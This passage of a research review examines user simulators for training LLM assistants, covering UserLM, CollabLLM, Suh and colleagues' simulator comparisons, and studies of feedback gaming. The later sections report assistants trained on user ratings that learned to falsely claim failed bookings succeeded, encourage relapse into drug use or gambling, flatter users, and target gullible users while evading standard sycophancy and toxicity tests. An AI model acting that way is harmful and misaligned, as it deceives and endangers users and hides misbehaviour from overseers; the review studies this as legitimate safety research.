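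| Rank correlation of ratings | Whether people and simulators put the same things higher | Ratings that are all too high or too low |
| Assistant's success rate | Whether tasks turn out as they do with people | Whether they succeed or fail for the same reasons |

The agent had lower success rates with all four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the simulators follow instructions too poorly to handle complex role-play, not because they are more realistic. UserLM's behavior gives this some support. It occasionally opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, and it used expressions of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

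This failure is unsurprising given how Naous and colleagues trained UserLM. It learned from one-line goals without details, whereas a τ-bench brief may contain an order number, a spending limit and a fallback if the first choice is unavailable. Naous and colleagues also count it as realistic when UserLM rephrases its goal, but a τ-bench customer must give an order number exactly to get a refund. People asking ChatGPT for help with an essay have little reason to prove who they are, so WildChat contains few conversations like those with an airline's agent.

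UserLM's component scores on the index are uneven, too. It gets 30.8 for communication style and 50.8 for information pattern, partly because it includes 4.8 details, such as order numbers, in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. But it gets 80.0 for error reaction, the third-best of the 31 simulators. That score is based on emotional words, accusations and changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, so it doesn't prove that UserLM responds to mistakes as people do.

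UserLM is probably a better choice than a prompted assistant for studying how people chat about writing. For a task with a detailed brief, a general-purpose model is currently safer, even though its politeness makes the agent's job easier. Zhou and colleagues tested only the version of UserLM that started from a base model. Testing the version that started from an assistant could help check their explanation. That version kept to its goal more reliably but sounded less human, so it should score higher on the customer-service tasks if instruction-following is the main problem.

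## Does an assistant trained with simulated users serve real users better?

Training with simulated users can make an assistant serve real users better, but the result depends on the simulator and on what the training rewards. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same assistant with different simulators and then asked people to compare the results. Training with a role-playing simulator produced no measurable gain for people, while a fine-tuned simulator produced a moderate one. People did benefit from assistants trained with role-playing simulators in two other studies, both of which rewarded the assistant partly for reaching a known goal.

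### The training loop, turn by turn

A judge that scores single answers has little reason to reward a clarifying question, because the benefit comes only after the user replies. Multi-turn training lets the conversation continue before anyone scores it. In the version that Suh and colleagues use, the steps are:

1. A language model reads a real conversation from WildChat and summarises what the user wanted, such as a shorter version of a text. This summary is the *intent*, $z$.
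2. The simulator receives the intent and opens the conversation, or the researchers open it with the real user's first message.
3. The assistant replies. It sees the conversation so far but never the intent.
4. The simulator reads the reply and either writes another message or ends the conversation. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until there are at most five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.
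5. Two judge models, which do see the intent, score the assistant's performance over the conversation from 0 to 10. The average of their scores is the reward.

Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ the assistant's reply, and $h_t$ the conversation up to and including that reply. The probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ with $n$ turns is

$$P(\tau \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{sim}}(u_t \mid z, h_{t-1})\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

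The intent appears in the simulator's factor but not in the assistant's, so the assistant can infer what the user wants only from what the user writes. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward and keeps the simulator fixed.

The algorithm is GRPO, applied to whole conversations instead of single answers. If five conversations from the same starting point score 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 7.4. Every reply in the last conversation becomes more likely, including any bad ones, because the conversation scored above the mean. Each assistant trained for about 300 steps of 320 conversations, or nearly 100,000 in total.

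An assistant trained with a predictable simulator practises on few kinds of situation, because the simulator's messages determine what the assistant faces after each reply. In a hypothetical case, 95% of a simulator's messages are clear and cooperative, compared with 70% of real users' messages. Over four follow-up messages, 81% of simulated conversations would contain only clear, cooperative messages, compared with 24% of real ones. In about three-quarters of real conversations, the assistant would therefore face a kind of message it has hardly practised on, and a poor reply to it makes the next message harder to handle too.

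### CollabLLM: rewarding replies for what comes later

The best-known favourable result comes from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They wanted an assistant that finds out what users are trying to do instead of answering a vague request at once. They scored each reply by how the conversation would probably turn out:

$$\text{reward}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\text{result}, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}\,\big]$$

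- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over ways the conversation could continue after the reply.
- $S$ compares the resulting document, code or answer with a reference $y_g$, which stands for the user's goal.
- The middle term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.
- $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant is.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation from each candidate reply. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and cost.

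One of their examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant writes the code immediately but makes choices the user never requested, such as removing common words. In another, it first asks what the user needs. A judge rated the first reply higher for immediate helpfulness. When the reward included two or three further turns, the second reply scored much higher, because the user's answers led to the right code.

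Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and report task performance 18.5% higher, in relative terms, than the best baseline, the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were small. With online DPO, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5% in maths and the pass rate rose from 11.0% to 13.0% in coding. Interactivity on document writing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the training had rewarded it directly. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing.

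The study with people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants, assigned at random: plain Llama, Llama with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. After at least eight turns, 56.9% of those with the trained model rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those with plain Llama. The trained model's users also spent 10.4% less time. Since everyone had to complete at least eight turns, much of the difference probably came from quicker turns.

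The trained assistant did not always ask at the right time. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for plain Llama. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

CollabLLM is good evidence that training with a role-playing simulator can help real users. Wu and colleagues trained with only one simulator, though, so we can't tell from their study whether a more realistic one would have helped more.

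### The same assistant with different simulators

Suh and colleagues designed their experiment to answer that question. The starting policy was always Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the algorithm, judges and scoring instructions stayed the same. The main simulators also shared an underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- The simplest role-playing simulator invented the whole user side from the intent. Its prompt came from *CollabLLM*.
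- A second role-playing simulator started with a real user's first message and invented the rest.
- A third also received a persona, such as an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who asks unrelated questions.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did. It also started with a real first message.

The 283 participants in the human study did the same three kinds of writing as in *CollabLLM*. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued the conversation from it. Suh and colleagues tested only three assistants with people: the starting policy, the one trained with the simplest role-playing simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

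| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against starting policy | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator-trained against starting policy | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator-trained against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The first interval includes a gain of almost five points, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from role-play training. The reasons people gave for their choices fit the numbers. They often called the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long when they wanted something short. They thought the role-play-trained assistant was thorough but stiff, and that it used too many bullet points.

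#### Personas and real first messages

Suh and colleagues compared all their assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant reads a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three judge models, none of which had supplied training rewards, then check the reply against about eleven requirements written for that conversation. In the table, an assistant wins a conversation if its reply meets more requirements than the starting policy's, and a tie counts as half a win.

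| Used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting policy) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing simulator, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing simulator, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real first messages helped more than personas. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them in 51.0% of conversations (±2.8 points), a range that includes an even split, although Suh and colleagues count personas among the methods that improve the assistant. Four personas written by researchers may add too little variety.

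The human result is also harder to interpret because the two assistants that people compared were trained on conversations that differed in who wrote the first message as well as who wrote the follow-ups. The assistants were 7.9 points apart on WildBench, and using a real first message accounted for 3.0 of those points. If people's preferences follow the same pattern, more than a third of the advantage came from the first messages. The fairer comparison is between the two simulators that both began with real first messages and had no personas. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won that comparison, with 60.0%, but Suh and colleagues did not repeat it with people.

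The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-play training also varied by task. It was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2), and not significant in maths or coding. The human study covered only writing, so its 58.1% might have been lower on a broader mix of tasks.

#### Larger simulators

Assistants trained with larger fine-tuned simulators performed better. They met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, though only the second increase exceeds the margin of error. Larger simulators also predicted real users' messages better, with perplexities of 4.85, 4.22 and 4.01.

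Role-playing simulators gained little from size or from a newer model. With personas and real first messages, replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-14B changed the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 57.5%, and Qwen3-32B raised it to 59.2%. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from scaling, though their table has one narrow exception: the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of conversations, with a margin of 2.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the 32-billion-parameter role-player. A more capable model may write more fluently when it plays a user, but real users' messages are often not fluent.

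### A rising score with the wrong partner

The training scores would not have shown any of this. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned simulator that they had not used to train the assistants. This simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The table gives the average judge score out of 100, with one row for each simulator used in testing.

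| Tested with | Starting policy | Trained with simplest role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

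The assistant trained with the simplest role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player. Testing it only this way would have made the training look successful. With the fine-tuned simulator, its score was 15.6 points lower.

Part of that drop occurs because the fine-tuned simulator is a harder user for any assistant. The starting policy also scored 7.6 points lower with it. The other 8 points come from over-specialised training, since that part of the training gain did not carry over. By contrast, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator kept its whole gain of about 20 points when tested with role-playing simulators it had not trained with.

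Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with a fine-tuned user simulator to one trained on role-play and real first messages. In tests with a role-playing simulator, the gap between the two assistants stayed about the same at every turn. Both did worse in later turns when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but the one trained on role-play declined faster.

However, a narrow range of simulated users can't explain the whole human result. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points more than the starting policy, yet people chose each of them almost equally often. One likely reason is that the scores in this table come from the same two judges that supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those judges score highly. On WildBench, which used separate judges, it scored only 2.5 points more. The two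 scales measure different things, but a smaller gain with separate judges is what we would expect if some of the 12 points came from over-optimisation.

Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore a useful way to expose a weak result, and it costs far less than recruiting people. It can't replace tests with real people, because it will still miss errors that the simulators or judges share.

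### How solid is the finding?

The simulators ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues repeated the WildBench experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The starting policy met 33.5% of requirements, compared with 36.1% after training with the simplest role-player and 42.9% after training with the fine-tuned simulator. This is reassuring because they trained each combination of assistant and simulator only once, so the margins of error cover the choice of conversations and raters but not variation between training runs.

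Both assistants are small and come from the Qwen family, whose models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. The human study guards well against this problem by including a role-play-trained assistant with the same starting policy, judges and algorithm. People did not prefer that assistant to the starting policy, so the gain from the fine-tuned simulator can't be one that any training of this kind would produce. It is still unknown whether larger assistants would gain as much, since a more capable starting policy may already cope with untidy requests.

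WildBench also somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, because both are based on data from WildChat users. The human result is more important because the 283 participants came from elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the simulator was needed. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies. They cut real conversations after each user message, had the assistant write the next reply, and had the usual judges score it. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements and won 49.3% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie. The single-reply assistant also beat every assistant trained with a role-playing simulator.

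WildBench favours single-reply training because it tests exactly what that method trains. In whole conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. That is a small gain for a training run that takes about 600 GPU-hours, much of which goes to running the simulator and judges. A group with enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could instead train the assistant on them directly. Nobody has asked people which of the two assistants they prefer.

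### Does this contradict CollabLLM?

The two studies used nearly the same role-playing prompt and the same writing tasks, but one found a clear gain for people and the other found none. They differ in enough other ways that both results could be right.

The two studies differed most in their rewards. Wu and colleagues compared the final result with a reference, penalized the assistant for length, and credited each reply separately for what it led to. The judges in the later study scored general helpfulness, and GRPO applied that score to every reply in the conversation. A vague reward makes it easier for the assistant to learn the habits of its judges and its simulated partner.

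The way people gave their opinions may also have mattered. Participants in *CollabLLM* worked with one assistant and rated the whole experience, while those in the later study chose between two replies at every turn. People may prefer a finished draft to a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to a better document three turns later, just as the judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the hasty code. Side-by-side choices could therefore hide the main benefit of multi-turn training. The studies also used different models, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o-mini in the earlier one and smaller Qwen models in the later one.

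A more recent study supports the idea that the reward matters. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. A judge model checked the assistant's final description for each missing detail, and the reward was the share it found.

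Training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2% when simulated users answered every question. The trained and untrained versions did about equally well when they had to write the description without asking anything, so the training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

The trained assistant also did better with real people, though the gain was smaller than with simulated users. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph with the trained or untrained assistant. Both assistants kept asking questions until the participant stopped them. With the trained one, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the final image improved on the person's first attempt by an average of 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085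 with the untrained one. M R and colleagues did not establish that people were more satisfied.

This simulated user had the easy task of supplying facts from a text, and participants likewise had a photograph to consult. A polite, orderly simulator can do that about as well as a person. In open-ended writing, where WildBench showed the largest benefit from a fine-tuned simulator, the assistant has to deal with changing wishes and vague complaints. A role-playing simulator is probably good enough when its main task is to provide information and the result can be checked against a goal. Testing this properly would require training assistants with both kinds of simulator under both kinds of reward.

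### Later training systems

The closest replication so far found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuned simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and followed the same WildBench procedure. The starting policy met 28.8% of the requirements, and training raised this to 39.8% with a role-playing simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one, a difference of 0.8 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment by Suh and colleagues, the difference between simulators with real first messages was 5.1 points.

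Naous and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the earlier ones, but 0.8 points is about as large as the variation they saw when they resampled answers from the same trained assistant. They used simulators with only 4 billion parameters, which may have limited the benefit of fine-tuning. They also rewarded the assistant after every turn instead of once per conversation, so the score for a reply may have depended less on how the simulator continued.

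Their main idea was to have the simulator supply the reward as well. Before each message, their simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. It learned this from assessments that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from real conversations. Training on these ratings brought the assistant to 41.4% and used less than half the computing power of training with a separate judge. But they evaluated the trained assistants on WildBench, not with people. A simulator that also gives the reward is a single point of failure, since the assistant can increase its reward by exploiting errors in either the simulator's messages or its ratings.

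Training with more difficult simulated users does not by itself produce a better assistant. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for shopping and booking tasks while randomly hiding sentences from the simulated customer's messages. Hiding about 40% of sentences cut a normally trained 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 53.9% to 41.2%. An agent trained with hidden sentences did no better with incomplete messages, at 39.2%, and did worse with complete ones, at 47.1%. Telling an agent that messages might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often on booking tasks but barely changed its success rate.

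Bao and colleagues think part of the trouble is that GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. When they instead compared turns from different conversations that had reached a similar point, training with incomplete messages worked better. On booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter agent succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% under ordinary GRPO. However, three runs of one training configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so differences of a few points between single runs, in this study and in others, may be due to chance.

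Training also makes simulation harder because the assistant keeps changing. A fine-tuned simulator has learned how people respond to the assistants in its data, and a new assistant may lead it into conversations unlike any it has seen. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) shows how much the assistant's style can matter. The same simulator completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of what it had just tried. The repetition reminded the simulator which options it had already covered. An assistant in training could therefore raise its score by learning to repeat details, even if people don't need the reminder.

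Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from a real one and continuing for only a few turns, so that the simulator has less time to drift. But short continuations would make it harder to learn the value of a question that helps later in the conversation. Another option is to periodically collect new conversations with people and retrain the simulator, though simulation was meant to avoid the cost of collecting them.

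Developers are also using reinforcement learning to make simulators more realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, which is trained with a second model that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones. If the second model stops learning, the simulated conversations become easier to recognise, so the developers keep retraining it. They trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with only one assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, so the paper doesn't show how it behaves with an assistant that changes.

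*MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulators built for training agents. Training on 13 categories of realistic behaviour raised the simulators' realism score on customer-service tasks from 73.9 to 80.2. It is unclear whether such scores predict how useful a simulator will be for training. Among the simulators that Suh and colleagues compared, those that more closely matched people in message length, meaning and when they ended conversations tended to produce better assistants. Similarity in word length and capitalisation was not clearly related to assistant quality.

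## What can simulated users show about models that learn to manipulate feedback?

An assistant trained on its users' ratings can earn better ones by helping users more or by *feedback gaming*, which means influencing or misleading raters, for instance with flattery, instead of serving them. Experiments with simulated users show that ordinary preference training can teach feedback gaming, even to a model with safety training. They can't show how common it would be in practice, because the experimenters decide which simulated users reward harmful answers. Evidence from real people is more limited, but it also suggests that preference training can have this effect.

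Simulation mainly saves money elsewhere in preference research, but in studies of manipulation it also avoids harming real users. An experiment with real users would have an assistant advise people struggling with drugs or gambling, then train it towards whatever advice they liked. Williams and colleagues cite this ethical problem and the cost of repeatedly deploying a model to collect ratings as reasons for not using real users.

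Companies still have reasons to train on users' ratings, and some chatbot companies already do. The ratings are free and keep arriving, they could help an assistant adapt to each person, and satisfied users come back.

### Four ways to please a user

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a good rating |
|---|---|---|
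| Therapy-talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for giving in |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | A good experience after doing it |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that hints at a political position | Agreement |

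Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, enough to give the assistant a new one each time. The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the same model usually supplied the simulated user's ratings. In the action-advice environment, GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings and predicted whether the user would go ahead with the action, because Llama's simulation of the user was not realistic enough.

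To get a rating, the researchers prompted the model to take the user's perspective and score the assistant's reply from 1 to 10. They used the probability $p(k)$ that the model gave to each score $k$:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

If the model put 60% on a score of 8 and 40% on a score of 9, the rating was 8.4. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The current assistant talks to simulated users, for one turn in therapy-talk and political-questions and two in the other settings.
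2. The simulated user rates each reply, and the average becomes the conversation's score.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. With the usual 160 conversations per environment, that means ten of each.
4. KTO trains the assistant on these examples, and the updated assistant starts again at step 1.

Models simulating users were very bad at following instructions to give an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Williams and colleagues did not use this simpler method. They trained until the ratings stopped rising and tested the version with the highest rating, since a company would probably choose that one.

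### What the assistant learned

Before this training, Llama almost always behaved well, apart from some cases in action-advice. The researchers gave it no examples of manipulation to copy, so KTO could only reinforce answers that the assistant happened to write. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Average ratings rose in every setting:

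| Setting | Before training | After training in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was tempted to use heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained assistant called it a great idea. In another setting, the assistant told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner even though the reservation system was down. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

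Some of this behaviour carried over, though unevenly, to settings the assistant had not trained on. The assistant trained on action-advice scored 7.68 in booking-assistance, where it consistently claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The assistant trained on exploitable therapy users scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the one trained on those questions. Training on bookings, however, slightly lowered the therapy score, from 4.30 to 3.87.

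Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy assistant write out its reasoning before it answered. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely described exploiting someone. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The written reasoning is hard to interpret because the prompt, which they call very extreme, pushed the assistant to keep questioning its own motives, and because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

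### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups, since a population in which everyone wants encouragement to relapse is unrealistic. The exploitable users rewarded support for the harmful habit, and the others rewarded help in resisting it. The assistant also received notes about each user, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

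When only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to treat them differently from the others. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and family sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The assistant offered to explore the causes when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

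Training on the mixed population raised the assistant's average rating with exploitable users from 4.30 to 6.50, about half the gain from training on exploitable users alone. Its average rating with other users rose slightly, from 6.79 to 7.14, while the assistant trained only on exploitable users scored 1.42 with them. A developer looking at average ratings would notice something wrong with the assistant trained only on exploitable users, but not with the one trained on the mixed population.

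The way training picks its examples may help explain why so few users could have such an effect. If the selection runs over all conversations together, as the published algorithm describes, a group that makes up 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples, because only the top 6.25% of conversations count. Real thumbs-up buttons may also over-represent people with strong reactions, though not necessarily to the same degree.

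#### How clear does the cue have to be?

The assistant also has to recognise who is exploitable. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is exploitable, given everything the assistant can see. Suppose a harmful answer raises an exploitable user's rating by $G$ and lowers another user's by $L$. It raises the expected rating only if $pG > (1-p)L$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}$$

Based on the published averages, $G$ is about $8.61 - 4.30 = 4.31$ and $L$ is about $6.79 - 1.42 = 5.37$, so a harmful answer has the higher expected score only when the chance that the user is exploitable is above about 55%.

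If half of all users are exploitable, a weak hint is enough to reach that level. If only 2% are, the odds that a given user is exploitable start at 1 to 49, and a cue has to be about 60 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. Notes that describe a user as gullible can easily be that informative in a simulation where only exploitable users have them.

Williams and colleagues tested less obvious cues, but only with half the users exploitable:

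- When the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target them even faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes the model more careful at first.
- When there were no notes but the opening messages differed fairly clearly, it also learned faster.
- When the opening messages differed only subtly, the assistant struggled in one-turn conversations but did better with a second turn.
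- When the opening messages were the same, it could tell users apart only from their replies. In this version and the previous one, 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users.

The colour experiment suggests that the assistant learns whichever cue predicts a high rating for harmful answers, and doesn't need to understand vulnerability to do so.

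With the weaker cues, the assistant probably could not target exploitable users in the same way if they made up only 2% of the population. In the two hardest versions, harmful answers were only 3.75 times as common with exploitable users as with others, far below the ratio of 60 needed under the rough calculation. Williams and colleagues also expect these figures to change with the share of exploitable users. The 2% result therefore applies to an assistant with clear information about its users. A long conversation history or a memory feature could provide that information, but a single message often wouldn't.

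### Why standard tests gave little warning

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained assistants. The first measures how much an assistant's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer is right or wrong. The second measures how much the assistant's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user claims to like, dislike or have written it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of the assistant's 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

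| Assistant | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

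The scores barely moved for the booking assistant and for the one trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable. They rose for the two most openly sycophantic assistants, so the tests could detect some problems. But action-advice training improved all three scores while making the assistant more manipulative.

The test questions come without notes about a gullible user, so they don't trigger misbehavior in an assistant that misbehaves only when it sees such notes. Quiz questions and poems are also very different from advice about drugs. The finding is a problem for anyone who relies on these tests, but it doesn't show that this kind of targeting is undetectable. Checking the assistant on conversations like those it trained on would be a better test, though usually only the developer has them.

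Neither of the two safeguards in the study reliably prevented harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce it, even when that data made up to 75% of the training mix. It did give the therapy assistant the best quiz and toxicity scores in the table. Filtering the training conversations with a judge model helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the assistant learned subtler manipulation.

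### How much of the result was in the prompts?

The obvious objection is that the researchers told the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In the overspending scenarios, the prompt used to get an exploitable user's rating said that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The prompt for the other users said the opposite. In booking-assistance, the instructions said the user doesn't like errors. The prompts for both groups of therapy users also said they hated replies that refused to engage.

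So the study shows what this kind of training does if some users would give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them and the assistant can recognise those users. It can't show how many such people there are or the rate of harm in a real product.

That is still worth knowing because the training could have failed, since the safety-trained starting policy rarely wrote the answers that would earn the highest ratings.

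Williams and colleagues accept part of the objection in their appendix, where they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for the booking tool to fail every time and for harmful actions always to lead to a good experience. They say these settings are enough for their purpose of showing that manipulation could emerge in plausible conditions, and that measuring how often it happens would require experiments in real use.

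Their main reply is that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. They expect such a minority because people like answers that agree with them, often rate advice before its effects show, and can't see everything an assistant does. They add that a few users may deliberately reward bad behaviour to corrupt the training.

This is a good reply to the complaint that most users aren't like that. It is weaker against doubts about the cue, since an assistant can't exploit a small minority it can't identify. The experiment also assumes that users' ratings are the only reward. A company would probably combine them with other signals, and the experiment doesn't show how much weight the ratings need before the assistant learns to manipulate users.

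The four settings are not equally convincing. I would trust booking-assistance most as a test of whether deception can earn good feedback, because it doesn't require unusually vulnerable users. Any user who can't see the failed tool call may thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist. Therapy-talk depends far more on the prompts. Its exploitable users already want encouragement, and the assistant supplies it, so "manipulation" is a strong word for what happens in a single reply. Action-advice involves more influence, since the user starts out undecided. But the user being persuaded is GPT-4o-mini, and the same arguments might not persuade a person.

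How extreme the answers became is also weaker evidence than the direction in which they changed. In three of the four settings, the assistant and its rater began as the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the assistant learned to give answers that Llama would score highly while playing a user. A real person with a temper might like some validation but still think it absurd to be told to shout more often.

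The model's small size also limits how far the result extends. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour rose sharply in those too, so the effect is not specific to Llama. A different algorithm, expert iteration, gave similar results but learned more slowly and less reliably. The experiments don't show whether a much larger assistant would retain its safety training better or be better at spotting exploitable users. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

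### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delaying feedback until the outcome is known removes the incentive to deceive. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the rater sees the outcome before giving feedback. For example, a customer who arrives at a restaurant and finds no reservation would no longer give the booking assistant a good rating.

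The main setting is an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or none. The assistant sees a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. Two similar settings involve restaurants and online courses.

This design lets researchers measure how well the customer did separately from how satisfied the customer felt. *True utility* is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. If the product meets it, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays \$1,800 when a suitable television was available for \$1,500 gets about 0.83.

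Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of feedback in terms of who predicts the outcome. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U$ is the expected utility of what the customer then does. With immediate feedback, the customer judges the advice using the belief $b$, which the assistant can distort by making false claims. With hindsight, the outcome comes from a separate model of the world, $P$, which does not take the conversation as input. $P$ may be wrong, but the assistant can't make $P$'s errors more favourable by misleading the customer.

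Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the feedback and the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, feedback with hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
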